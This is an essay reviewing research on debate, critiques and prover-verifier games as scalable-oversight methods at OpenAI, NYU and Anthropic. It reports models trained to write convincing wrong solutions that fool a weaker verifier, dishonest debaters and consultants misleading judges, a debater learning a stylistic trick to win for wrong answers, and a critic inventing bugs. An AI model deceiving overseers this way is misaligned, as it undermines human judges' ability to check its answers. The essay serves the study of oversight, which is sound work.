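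Saunders and colleagues also asked whether models could explain all the flaws they could detect. Their test compares two ways of choosing between a pair of answers from the same model:

1. The model scores both answers for how likely they are to contain a flaw, and the researchers keep the better one.
2. The model writes a critique of each, a person judges how serious and valid the critiques are, and the researchers keep the answer with the less damaging one.

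Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first method yields a good answer 70% of the time and the second 65%. The five-point difference is the discriminator-critique gap. A positive gap suggests that the model can recognise some bad answers but cannot, or does not, point out their flaws to a person.

For summaries, the gap was positive and changed little as models got larger. Across four synthetic tasks, the gap was positive for a logic puzzle, negative for addition and reading-comprehension questions, and showed no consistent trend with model size. Larger models wrote better critiques, but the researchers could not show that the critiques were catching up with what the models could detect.

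A critic that can tell an answer is wrong but cannot locate the flaw cannot write a useful critique. This is close to the problem of obfuscated arguments that stopped the human debates. Saunders and colleagues list as a limitation that their approach does not deal with problems a model cannot put into words. If OpenAI moved to critiques to get away from obfuscated arguments, it chose a method with much the same weakness. I think this counts somewhat against the idea that OpenAI changed methods because of that finding alone, although critiques did let researchers measure the problem with models instead of arguing about examples.

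The 2022 work keeps debate's use of an AI system to criticize an answer and a person to judge whether the criticism is good. But the model that wrote the answer does not defend it, and neither side is trained to beat the other. The researchers wrote that earlier debate experiments with people had generally produced mixed results, but did not give that as their reason for choosing critiques. They thought critiques would be the easiest form of help to measure, and still saw potential in experiments with schemes similar to debate.

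### The Superalignment plan

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company and its chief scientist. The team aimed to work out within four years how to align superintelligence, meaning AI systems far smarter than people. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

The plan was to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher, make sure it could be trusted, and give it most of the remaining work. Developers would need scalable oversight to train it on research that they could not fully check. Leike told Filan that alignment research was suitable because it is easier to recognise a good paper than to write one. The team would also use methods that played no part in training, such as examining the model's internal workings, to tell whether the system was trustworthy or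 only pretending to be.

Leike still counted debate as a form of scalable oversight. He named it first when Filan asked for typical examples, before recursive reward modelling and amplification, but the example he worked through in detail was a critique model.

He also had doubts about experiments that use experts to check whether laypeople working with an AI system reached the right answer. His team had asked people who could not program to find problems in code with an assistant's help, and they "didn't even know how to ask the right questions". In alignment research, experts disagree so much that nobody has a reliable answer key. He preferred to plant a known flaw in an answer and count how often people found it, which does not require knowing the perfect answer. OpenAI's next paper on critiques did this on a much larger scale.

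### Critics for code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to review code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one as if they had caught it in a review. To make the bugs harder to catch, the researchers asked contractors to check that a critic model missed each one in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used reinforcement learning to train the critic to score well on it.

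Raters who do not know what is wrong with a program may reward a critique for sounding expert. Inserting the bugs meant that raters already knew about one serious bug and could at least check whether the critique mentioned it.

Contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself. The model also caught far more inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. By a rough extrapolation, a larger model without the special training would have needed about 30 times as much computing power in pretraining to match the improvement in catching inserted bugs.

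The researchers then ran the critic on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique and confirmed a substantial problem in 24% of cases. Second reviewers working without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. That comparison probably overstates how much critiques help reviewers find problems, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had already flagged. But it does show that the critic was useful for choosing which answers to recheck.

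The critic also invented bugs. Longer critiques caught more real problems and included more false ones, and McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training. They could adjust it by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward score + *λ* × number of passages criticised,

where a larger *λ* favours longer critiques. People working with the critic wrote more complete reviews than people alone and included fewer invented bugs than the critic alone.

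When a critique reports a bug that does not exist, the human reviewer has to notice the mistake, whereas in a debate the model that wrote the code could dispute the report. The researchers acknowledged that a single critique may be "substantially weaker" than a multi-turn procedure such as debate or consultancy. They also did not test whether training ChatGPT on the improved feedback would make it write better code, because that would have been too expensive.

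They objected to the tasks used in earlier debate research. They called multiple-choice questions about science-fiction stories the judges had not read a toy setting that had been invaluable early on, and wrote that oversight methods now had to work in more realistic settings. They still cited the studies as evidence that debate could help, so their objection was a reason to work on code reviews rather than a judgment that debate had failed.

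### Helpful and sneaky provers

The other 2024 project was closer to debate training. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) wanted models to write solutions that a weaker checker could follow. They used grade-school maths problems with known answers. A large model, the prover, had to write convincing solutions that were correct in its helpful role and wrong in its sneaky role. A much smaller model, the verifier, estimated whether each solution was correct.

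Training went in rounds. The verifier first learned from a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions, including those from provers in earlier rounds. The prover then trained against this verifier. Let *V* be the verifier's score for a solution, minus the average score for the solutions sampled alongside it. The reward was

*R* = *sV* if *V* > 0, and −1 otherwise,

where *s* is +1 if the solution suited the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky) and −1 if it did not. So a sneaky prover did best with a wrong solution that the verifier found more convincing than usual.

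Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier, and its mistakes became subtler. Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. It became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust. The researchers could not rule out that different settings would have worked in those cases.

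The researchers also gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. Training the prover only for correct answers made its solutions harder for people to check. After training against the verifier, the helpful prover's solutions were more often correct than at the start and about as easy to check. It still solved fewer problems than the prover trained only for correctness, a gap the researchers call a legibility tax. People also got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors over the rounds of training, though the researchers warn that this finding came from a pilot study with design flaws.

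The game keeps several parts of debate that the critique papers leave out: a model trained to mislead, a judge weaker than the system it checks, and a reward for convincing that judge. But the judge, called the verifier, sees one solution at a time, and nobody points out the sneaky prover's mistake, which Kirchner and colleagues say makes the set-up more like consultancy. A bigger difference is that the training needs the correct answers, both to teach the verifier and to reward the prover, while debate was supposed to work where nobody has them. The researchers left training without such labels to future work.

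### The end of the team

Both papers appeared in July 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the team that produced them. Hetzner reported in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (2024) that Leike had left OpenAI in May, within hours of Sutskever. Days later OpenAI broke up the Superalignment team, less than a year after announcing it, according to Newsio's *OpenAI dissolves team focused on long term AI risks* (2024). By the time the prover-verifier paper came out, three of its six authors had left the company. Leike went to Anthropic, which had already been running its own debate experiments with language models.

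## New York University: two null results, then a positive one

While OpenAI was moving to critiques, Samuel Bowman's group at New York University (NYU) went back to debates between people, using reading comprehension instead of physics. In two studies from 2022, judges who read arguments for both answers did no better than judges who saw only quotations. In 2023 the group reported that judges were right ten percentage points more often after a debate than after a consultancy. But it had also changed the debaters, the judges, the length of the debates and the baseline, so it is hard to tell which change mattered.

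### Questions that take twenty minutes to answer

The group needed questions that people answer reliably when they have time to read and badly when they don't. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) had collected such questions in *QuALITY* to test language models on long documents. They hired 22 writers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, to read texts of up to 6,000 words and write ten multiple-choice questions about each. Most of the texts were old science-fiction stories.

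Five people saw each question, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and 5 more seconds to answer. Other people read the whole text with no time limit. A question counted as hard if most of the timed readers got it wrong, and about half of the 6,737 questions were hard by this measure. The majority answer of three new readers without a time limit was right on 89.1% of the hard questions.

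Bowman's group used reading time as a stand-in for expertise. Reading one of the stories properly takes about 20 minutes. If a debate could make someone who had not read the story nearly as accurate as someone who had, that would be some evidence that debate can help non-experts supervise experts. Researchers call this kind of experiment sandwiching.

### One argument for each answer

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) started with the simplest possible debate, in which neither side could reply to the other. People wrote the arguments because the language models of the time handled long texts poorly. For each question, the researchers kept the right answer and a tempting wrong one, and assigned each to a different writer from a group of 14 experienced freelancers. The two writers read the text and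 worked independently, each arguing in at most 500 characters with up to three short quotations as evidence. Writers earned 10 cents each time a judge chose their answer if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

The judges were 194 workers on Mechanical Turk. They had 90 seconds with the full text, and could click on a quotation to see it in context. In one condition they had only the text, in another they also had both sides' quotations, and in the last they had the arguments as well. The researchers reported accuracy separately according to who had found the wrong answer tempting:

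| Who found the wrong answer tempting | Text only | Text and quotations | Text, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried and careful readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

In every row, the quotations raised accuracy and adding the arguments lowered it slightly. The study was large enough to show a gain of a few points. The researchers released 1,472 pairs of arguments, and three judges answered each question in each condition, giving more than 4,000 judgements per condition.

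In a follow-up survey of 91 judges, 51 said they had used the arguments and 21 said they had come to ignore them, often because the arguments had misled them. Judges who reported reading the arguments were no more accurate than those who reported ignoring them. Lack of time does not seem to explain this, because pilot judges did about equally well with 60, 90 or 120 seconds. Parrish and colleagues thought rebuttals might have helped, since nobody had pointed out the faults in the misleading argument. They did not regard the result as strong evidence against debate in general.

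### Three readings of the first result

When Bowman announced the result online, he called it "a very slight update" towards thinking that debate is difficult to use in practice. He said it probably should not change anyone's view of debate unless they cared about this very constrained version. His group planned to let the debaters rebut one another next.

Barnes replied by describing OpenAI's own trials of debates about a short story. Her team had concluded that "we don't expect debate to work robustly in these cases." If the question is whether a passage implies something, the debaters may not know why they think it does. They start with expectations about what such a text is likely to mean and adjust them in response to its style and word choice. Often they can't say which words changed their minds, so an opponent can't test their reasons.

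She also described a problem with scattered evidence. An honest debater may have ten quotations that each support the answer weakly. To win, the debater has to show that the quotations add up rather than repeat one point, and that requires a fair estimate of how much support each one adds. But Barnes guessed that NYU's null result came from the debates being too short, not from either problem.

Christiano strongly suspected that debates with several turns could handle these questions. He wrote that if they could not, it would be "a pretty significant update" about debate or human reasoning. He acknowledged that the debates might have to become complicated and that another method might be easier. He was also keen for more people to work on the dataset, although he had stopped working on debate himself.

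Bowman replied to Barnes that his group already accepted that debate would fail on some questions. The group wanted to find out whether there were large families of questions on which debate would usually lead to the right answer, and whether on the rest it would leave the judge undecided instead of wrong.

All three could therefore accept the null result without changing their minds much. Barnes was pessimistic because of earlier trials at OpenAI, and Christiano was optimistic because he expected longer debates to work.

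### A round of counter-arguments

The next study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added one reply from each side. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues reused the earlier arguments and hired new writers to rebut them. They also chose their judges more carefully, trying out 32 freelancers and keeping the 16 who did best. Judges had up to five minutes for each judgement and could again consult the text. They answered once after the opening arguments and again after the counter-arguments. A comparison condition showed only the quotations.

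Judges could also abstain. The initial bonus scheme made answering worthwhile if they were at least 60% sure, and the researchers later raised this threshold to 75%. Judges' final answers were right 74.8% of the time with quotations alone and 72.2% with arguments and counter-arguments under the initial scheme. These figures fell to 66.7% and 64.7% under the stricter scheme because judges abstained more. Excluding abstentions, judges were right about 81% of the time without arguments and 78% with them under the initial scheme, and about 83% either way under the stricter one. None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant.

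Poor writing does not seem to have been the problem. Members of the research team read the arguments on four texts and gave them average scores above 7 out of 10. They found that 90% of the counter-arguments for right answers, and 85% of those for wrong answers, clearly responded to the other side. They also noticed that the honest writer had a strong advantage when one answer was plainly false, because he or she could point to facts in the text. The arguments were more evenly matched on questions about something like a story's mood, where both answers could be partly right.

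Parrish and colleagues were firmer this time, concluding that debate is not a helpful format for reading comprehension, though it might still help with highly technical tasks. Bowman wrote in the same online discussion that the group was still broadly optimistic about debate, but not for this task or with such limits on time and discussion. The group would try other settings and quickly give up on those that didn't work. However, its first positive result came from the same set of questions.

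### Longer debates about hidden stories

For the 2023 study, Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people who took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from NYU's competitive debate team. The debaters read the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and verified quotations. In 91% of debates, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, so the naive baseline was close to chance.

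Both debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. The judge then asked questions, reported a probability for each answer, and either stopped or accepted a small penalty for another round. In each round a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotations. A consultant had twice as much space, so the judge could receive the same amount of text under either method.

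The group collected data from February to August 2023:

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sessions | 154 | 96 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Share of the story quoted | 3.5% | 5.8% |
| Judge's average score | −0.89 | −1.24 |

The researchers estimated that accuracy could reach at most about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as right. On that estimate, debate closed (84 − 50) / (92.5 − 50) = 80% of the gap between guessing and full information, and consultancy closed about 56%. The average consultancy also scored below −1, the score judges would have got by stopping at once on 50%.

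Consultants quoted more of the story than debaters did, but judges still did worse with them. Dishonest consultants deceived judges 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get a key piece of evidence from a dishonest consultant. An opponent in a debate would have had a strong incentive to present that evidence.

The ten-point difference is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). With samples of this size, its standard error is about five points, so the true advantage might be very small or nearly twice as large. The comparison was also not fully randomised, because the group developed consultancy only in June, when some of the participants had already changed. After Michael and colleagues adjusted for who was judging, the result was still only just significant (*p* = 0.0487).

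The researchers also tried GPT-4 as the debater and the consultant, and found no advantage for debate. Judges were 78% accurate after debates and 80% accurate after consultancies. They found GPT-4 easier to see through when it argued for a wrong answer. The researchers thought current models might be too poor at argument and deception for debate to make a difference yet. Anthropic explored this possibility with stronger debaters.

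### What changed, and what nobody can separate

Michael and colleagues pointed to three differences from the earlier studies: open-ended length, questions from the judge, and a judge who could not look at the story. The studies also differed in other ways:

| | Single-turn, 2022 | Two-turn, 2022 | Open-ended, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the text | 90 seconds | Up to 5 minutes per judgement | Quotations only |
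| Exchange | One argument each | Argument and counter-argument | Until the judge stops |
| Judge can ask questions | No | No | Yes |
| Debaters | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly student debaters |
| Judges | 194 online workers | 16 selected freelancers | The debaters and researchers themselves |
| Baseline | Both sides' quotations | Both sides' quotations | One consultant |

Length could matter because debaters have more reason not to lie when their opponent may always get another reply. In 25% of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either debater could rebut the other, which fits this explanation. But the researchers did not assign debates to different lengths, and judges may have stopped early because those debates already seemed one-sided.

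Questions from the judge probably helped too. In pilot debates without questions, judges stayed confused about basic points, and honest debaters often stopped too soon because they overestimated how convincing they had been. But judges could also question consultants, so questions alone cannot explain why debate did better than consultancy.

The 2022 judges could search the story themselves. Michael and colleagues suggested that these judges might have learned more from skimming it than from the arguments, and so paid the arguments little attention. When the story was hidden, judges could no longer skim it instead of relying on the arguments.

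The results are harder to compare than the section title suggests because the baseline changed. The 2022 studies tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the best quotations from both sides. The 2023 study tested whether two opposed debaters help a judge more than one adviser who may be lying and who chooses quotations for only one side. Both the null and positive results could be right if evidence from both sides is very useful but the arguments around it add little.

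To test this, researchers could hide the story and show one group of judges both sides' quotations without the arguments. The pilot for the two-turn study nearly did this. Its judges gave their first two answers before seeing the text, some with arguments and some with quotations alone, but the researchers used the pilot to select judges and set a time limit. The 2023 study had no condition with quotations alone.

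### How the three readings fared

Bowman was right that the first null result was weak evidence about other forms of debate. His later pessimism about the task itself was premature, since debate beat consultancy on the same dataset within a year. But his hope that debate would fail gracefully has less support. When judges in human debates were at least 95% confident, they were right only 88% of the time. If developers used those verdicts to train a model, they would sometimes reward it for a wrong answer that the judge was sure about.

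Barnes's explanation for the null result, that the debates were too short, fits the 2023 study, but so do several other explanations. The study only weakly tested her worry about reasons that debaters cannot put into words. The researchers classed just 4% of the debates that judges got wrong, or about one debate, as requiring large inferences beyond the text. But they had selected questions on which every careful reader agreed, which would have removed many of the disputes about subtext that worried her.

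Her doubt about robustness also remains. Judges averaged 84% accuracy, below the 90% target her team had set at OpenAI, although every judge in the better half reached at least 90%. Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem, but a dishonest debater has less opportunity to build one when a debate can be decided by a few quotations from a story than when it depends on a long chain of physical reasoning.

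Christiano's prediction was the most accurate, because longer debates worked reasonably well without having to be very complicated. Sessions averaged about 1,000 words. The two-turn study had added a rebuttal without success, but one fixed reply hardly tests his idea. The 2023 result doesn't show that the extra turns helped, because the judges also no longer had access to the story, and the next NYU study gave a reason to doubt that the turns made the difference.

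### Training a model to win debates

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a language model to debate instead of using people. The model was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a small open model from Meta. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they had trained on human verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies so that its confidence would better match its accuracy. The judge could not see the story or ask questions.

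The debater first learned to imitate transcripts of human and GPT-4 debates, then practised against itself. At each of its turns it wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. The judge's average confidence in the debater's side at the end of those branches gave each speech a reward *r*. The researchers then used a variant of direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model to make the better of two outputs more likely. The usual version records only which output is better. Theirs also used the size of the difference, setting the target preference for speech A over speech B at

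1 / (1 + e^(−7(*r*_A − *r*_B))).

For example, if A led to an average confidence of 70% and B to 50%, the target would be about 80%. The debater's reward never depended on which answer was correct, unlike the rewards in OpenAI's prover-verifier training.

After training, the debater beat its earlier, imitation-only version 82.5% of the time. The judge's accuracy rose by four points when the trained model debated a copy of itself. Training a consultant also made it more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate. The trained debater quoted about twice as much of the story, while the consultant quoted less and repeated itself more. Debate's supporters had hoped for this kind of difference, because it suggests that having an opponent makes empty persuasion less effective. However, in the group's preliminary experiments with one speech per side, accuracy had also risen with skill in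 consultancy-style baselines.

Arnesen and colleagues also split the advantage over consultancy into parts by adding two stronger baselines. The accuracies are averages over models at different stages of training:

| Method | What the judge sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side's case | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side's case separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
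| Double consultancy | Both cases together, written without sight of each other | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases together, with replies | 77% |

Showing the judge both sides accounts for seven points of the nine-point accuracy gap between single consultancy and debate. The other two come from everything specific to debate, including the replies and the different training. Judges were just as accurate after one-turn debates, which allowed no replies, as after two-turn debates. The researchers found little evidence that rebuttals affected the judge's decisions.

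This finding helps explain the 2022 results. Those judges had quotations for both answers even in the comparison condition, so they may already have had most of what makes debate better than a single consultant. The finding also leaves debate's central assumption about refuting lies largely untested, because the judge became more accurate without relying much on refutation. Human debaters may refute each other better than models do. In 2023, judges rated people well above GPT-4 for how directly they answered their opponents.

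The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was much more capable than the model that debated, so the debaters' only advantage in this experiment was access to the story. Google DeepMind tested weaker judges separately.

### What the experiments still lacked

By late 2023 Bowman, by then also at Anthropic, thought the group had learned most of what it could from the reading task. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* he said that, after many months of intensive work, there might be no easy way left to raise accuracy on QuALITY. He wanted questions on which careful, well-resourced judges would still need the debaters. His group had helped create GPQA, a set of such questions in biology, physics and chemistry written by people with doctoral-level training. Scientists from other fields struggle with them even with tens of minutes and a search engine. But GPT-4 with search answered only 39% correctly,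 so a full test with AI debaters would have to wait for better models. Bowman also asked what would happen if the simplest argument for an answer was too complex for any judge.

In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, an October talk, Michael (2024) saw a path forward but listed several gaps. The positive results came from one domain, and Google DeepMind had not found the same benefit on questions without a hidden text. The experiments showed that a judge could become more accurate, but developers need to know whether training on the judge's verdicts makes the model more truthful. Researchers also had not worked out how to design a reward that pushes the model in the right direction when both answers under debate are wrong.

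He also rejected the argument that a method for making AI systems truthful would solve alignment, since people could then ask the systems what to do. An overseer can check whether a system followed an instruction, but may not know what the person who gave it really wanted, and that person may also be mistaken about what they want. He most wanted to work on this problem next.

Michael thought that models were still not very good at debating or judging, and that debate would need a lot of human feedback to become competitive. He compared the investment required to what companies already spend on RLHF, and expected organisations with plenty of staff and computing power to be best placed to make it.

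## Anthropic: tests with language models as debaters

Bowman's group at NYU shared its plan for debate research with colleagues at Anthropic, who could train large language models to argue. In 2023 Anthropic trained a debater and a judge together. The judge became somewhat more accurate, but stronger debaters did not clearly help it. A 2024 paper written partly at Anthropic found that more persuasive debaters did make judges more accurate. Anthropic has since recommended debate as a research topic, but its alignment blog lists no debate experiments from January 2025 to July 2026.

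### Answers that no human could otherwise give

In his December 2023 talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman said he wanted to use language models to answer factual questions that no human could otherwise answer. He cared more about trusting the answers than about getting one to every question. For example, a molecule that a model proposes to treat a new disease is of little use unless people know the model is reliable. He also thought reliable answers would make AI systems safer, because a deceptive system would often have to convince people of something false.

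*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) summarises a plan written up by Bowman and Tamera Lanham, of Anthropic. OpenAI's team had used a series of rules to narrow each debate to one small claim. The Anthropic-NYU plan has no such rules, and the judge assesses the whole argument. The debaters learn what convinces the judge, while the judge practises on questions with known answers to learn which kinds of argument to trust. Radhakrishnan expected this approach to be less brittle than the original scheme, but to make some questions extremely resource-intensive to settle and others perhaps impossible.

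The judge may also leave a debate undecided if neither side makes a complete and convincing case. The plan included this rule so that obfuscated arguments would lead to no verdict instead of a wrong one. But a careful judge would also have to leave some debates with long honest arguments undecided, since Barnes and Christiano had found such arguments hard to tell apart from obfuscated ones. Bowman accepted this drawback. He expected a winning case to be "pretty close to a proof" in many debates, which would make them long and expensive.

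The opponent's criticism and the high standard of evidence both protect the judge against a false answer. Bowman called them somewhat redundant but wanted both, because without an opponent everything would depend on the judge never making a mistake. An audience member asked why the debaters should not argue for what they believe, as scientists do in peer review. Bowman replied that we can't assume a model's stated belief is the answer its evidence best supports. He thought a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are suspect, was a better comparison.

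Another questioner worried that training would teach debaters to use fallacies that people tend to miss. Bowman said the judges could be a small, heavily trained group, because he did not expect to offer debate to ordinary users. He saw it as a last resort for checking safety, or checking that other methods of getting truthful answers work. He suspected careful judges would learn to stop falling for any fallacy that someone pointed out to them often enough, and said that if they could not, "none of this works".

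### Training Claude 2 to argue

Radhakrishnan's experiments at Anthropic were a first test of whether models like Claude 2, the company's leading model in 2023, were good enough for debate research. In earlier attempts at Anthropic, the models had not engaged with their opponents and had lost coherence over several rounds, so Radhakrishnan had each side write a single speech without seeing the other's.

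The questions came from QuALITY, the reading-comprehension set that the NYU group had used, with two answers to each question and the story hidden from the judge. Radhakrishnan used 1,586 questions for training and kept another 500 for testing. Each training debate went as follows:

1. A version of Claude 2 reads the story and writes one argument for each answer.
2. A program checks the quotations and marks those that match the story as verified.
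3. The judge, also a version of Claude 2, reads both arguments and gives each answer a score.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the debater for the argument that won and penalises it for the one that lost.
5. The judge learns to predict the correct answer from the question and the arguments.

The reward in step 4 is the difference between the judge's scores for the two answers, which equals the logarithm of the odds the judge gives them. If the judge gives answer A 75% and answer B 25%, the reward is ln(75/25) ≈ 1.1 for the argument for A and −1.1 for the argument for B. The debater's reward did not depend on which answer was correct. Radhakrishnan at first added a reward from a separate model of human preferences, but found it unnecessary.

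Training runs were expensive, so Radhakrishnan first tried a cheaper substitute called best-of-*n* selection. The debater writes *n* arguments for its answer, and the researchers keep the one that makes the judge most confident in that answer. They wanted to check that the model could argue reasonably for wrong answers, that debaters won more often with a larger *n*, and that the judge did better with the arguments than without them. The results were good enough to go ahead with training.

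The judge's accuracy on the 500 test questions rose over 50 steps of training. Radhakrishnan also trained a "blind" judge, which saw only the question and the two answers:

| Training steps | Judge with arguments | Blind judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 points |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 points |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 points |

The blind judge did not improve, so the other judge had probably learned to assess arguments rather than to guess which answers tend to be right. With 500 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about two points, so the rise of 4.6 points is encouraging but not conclusive.

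Training also made the debater better at winning. Bowman put the improvement at about 100 points on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess in which a lead of that size means winning about 64% of the time. Radhakrishnan read around 30 debates without knowing which version of the model had written them, and thought the trained debater had generally got better at finding evidence for its side.

But the two improvements were not clearly connected. The accuracies in the table are averages over debaters of different strengths, so the rise came from training the judge. When Radhakrishnan compared debaters in front of the same judge, using stronger ones did not greatly affect its accuracy. This was disappointing, because debate is supposed to help judges more as the debaters improve. Radhakrishnan thought it was "not clear that this should be a significant negative update" and suspected that current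 models were not capable enough.

Judges also did much worse when the dishonest debater was stronger than the honest one, although the fully trained judge was less affected. In self-play both sides are the same model, which should prevent large differences in skill, but a model could still be better at arguing for false answers than for true ones.

Early in the project, before the team trained the judge alongside the debater, the debater learned the stylistic trick of opening its case for a wrong answer by granting that the right one might seem correct "at first glance". Training the judge solved this, but it required the correct answers, as did OpenAI's prover-verifier training.

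Radhakrishnan concluded that debate showed promise "in a simple and constrained setting", enough for Anthropic to continue with the rest of the plan. Bowman called the results "pretty encouraging". Arnesen and colleagues, who trained their own debater at NYU a year later, said the same work had failed to show a significant increase in judge accuracy. Both readings are reasonable. Radhakrishnan wanted to know whether such training was feasible with current models, and it was. The results did not show that training a model to debate makes the judge more accurate, which was the question Arnesen and colleagues cared about.

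Radhakrishnan's most important next step was to test debate on new tasks. Researchers would train the judge on tasks with known answers, then train only the debater on an unfamiliar task. If debate works, the judge should gradually become reliable on the new task without seeing the correct answers. This setup is much closer to how developers would use debate. Radhakrishnan also wanted to use human judges and test whether debate would still work if the models were scheming against their developers.

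### Debates between stronger models

Khan and nine colleagues published the larger study a few months later. Four of the ten were at Anthropic, namely Bowman, Radhakrishnan, Ethan Perez and Kshitij Sachan. Perez was also at FAR AI and Sachan at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. Khan, Laura Ruis, Edward Grefenstette and Tim Rocktäschel were at University College London. John Hughes and Dan Valentine were in MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, and Hughes also worked at the speech-recognition company Speechmatics. Khan led the project, Hughes ran the experiments with language models, and Valentine ran those with people. Sachan worked on infrastructure, and the other Anthropic researchers mainly advised. The paper therefore shows that Anthropic's researchers were still interested in debate, but it was not mainly an Anthropic experiment.

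The debates again used hidden stories from QuALITY, but each now had three rounds, with up to 150 words per speech. Consultants could use 300 words per speech, so that judges received about the same amount of text. In the main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo played both debaters and consultants, and the researchers used best-of-16 selection to pick its most persuasive arguments. The judges were language models and 21 people, chosen from 30 for how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions.

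| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% |

With a language model as judge, debate closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between having no help and having the full story. The figure for human judges is less certain because Khan and colleagues did not test them with the full story. They used as a ceiling the 89% accuracy of the people who had checked the original questions, but expected the true ceiling to be higher because they had kept only questions that every careful reader answered correctly. Debate closed 97% of the gap if the ceiling is 89%, and 70% if it is 100%.

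The human test produced 953 judgements, but on only 47 questions. It was also the last in a series of tests with different prompts, models and lengths of argument. Human accuracy after debates in which the judge asked no questions was between 86% and 92% throughout the series, and always higher than after consultancy, so the advantage does not seem to depend on one lucky set-up. The baseline without help came from a separate run on 24 questions, so some of the 28-point gain might reflect differences between the questions.

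Human judges were just as accurate when they only read a finished debate as when they could question the debaters after each round. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, since a judge who can ask questions can direct the debate towards whatever is still unclear. The NYU group had seen judges' questions as one possible reason for its positive result.

Human judges were also more reliable when they were confident. Excluding debates in which the judge was less than 75% sure left 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of those. This is what Bowman wanted from undecided debates, though some confident verdicts were still wrong.

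### Did persuasion help the truth?

Radhakrishnan had found no clear link between the strength of the debaters and the accuracy of the judge. Khan and colleagues tested this again with a wider range of debaters. They made 20 debaters from four language models, using best-of-*n* selection, rewriting in response to critiques, or both. The debaters then played a tournament before GPT-4-Turbo as judge. In each match, both debaters argued both sides of every question, so that neither gained from being assigned easier answers. The researchers used the results to give each debater an Elo rating *E*, chosen to fit

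win rate of debater 1 = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

This measures persuasiveness without using the correct answers. The researchers then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on a separate set of 400 questions and measured how often the judge was right.

Judges were more accurate with the more persuasive debaters. All the debaters argued better for correct answers than for wrong ones, and this gap was larger for the more persuasive debaters. But in consultancy, more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggested that ordinary training had already taught the models to argue well for correct answers, so selecting for persuasiveness mostly improved their arguments for wrong ones. In debate, the opponent seems to have kept these better arguments from misleading the judge.

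The type of model best predicted a debater's rating, with GPT-4-Turbo rated highest. Part of the correlation may therefore exist only because more capable models find better evidence. But accuracy also rose when the researchers made the same model more persuasive through best-of-*n* selection. The link was weaker when a model other than the judge selected the arguments.

Human judges also did worse with debates between weaker models than with those between GPT-4-Turbo debaters. But the two weaker models produced very similar results with people, even though language-model judges had rated one of them 139 points higher. People and language models may be persuaded by different things, so a debater trained to convince a language model might not help a person as much.

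It is hard to say why this study found an effect when Radhakrishnan's 2023 study did not. The debaters in the 2023 study were all versions of Claude 2, and a narrow range of skill can hide a correlation. The additional rounds are a less likely explanation, because language-model judges in the 2024 study did best after only one or two rounds.

### Quotations without arguments

Khan and colleagues also ran a test that the NYU studies lacked, in which the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, read both sides' quotations from a story it could not see but none of their arguments. The judge did much better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, and worst with arguments alone. The debaters' own words helped the dishonest side. The researchers kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find them more natural to read and they are closer to how people use language models.

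This supports the suspicion that the 2022 judges gained little from arguments because they already had the best quotations from both sides. It also suggests that debate raised accuracy mainly by making two opponents search for quotations, not by helping the judge follow difficult reasoning.

Human judges may have used debates similarly. In a survey during the project, 81% of the 16 judges who replied said they relied mostly on quotations.

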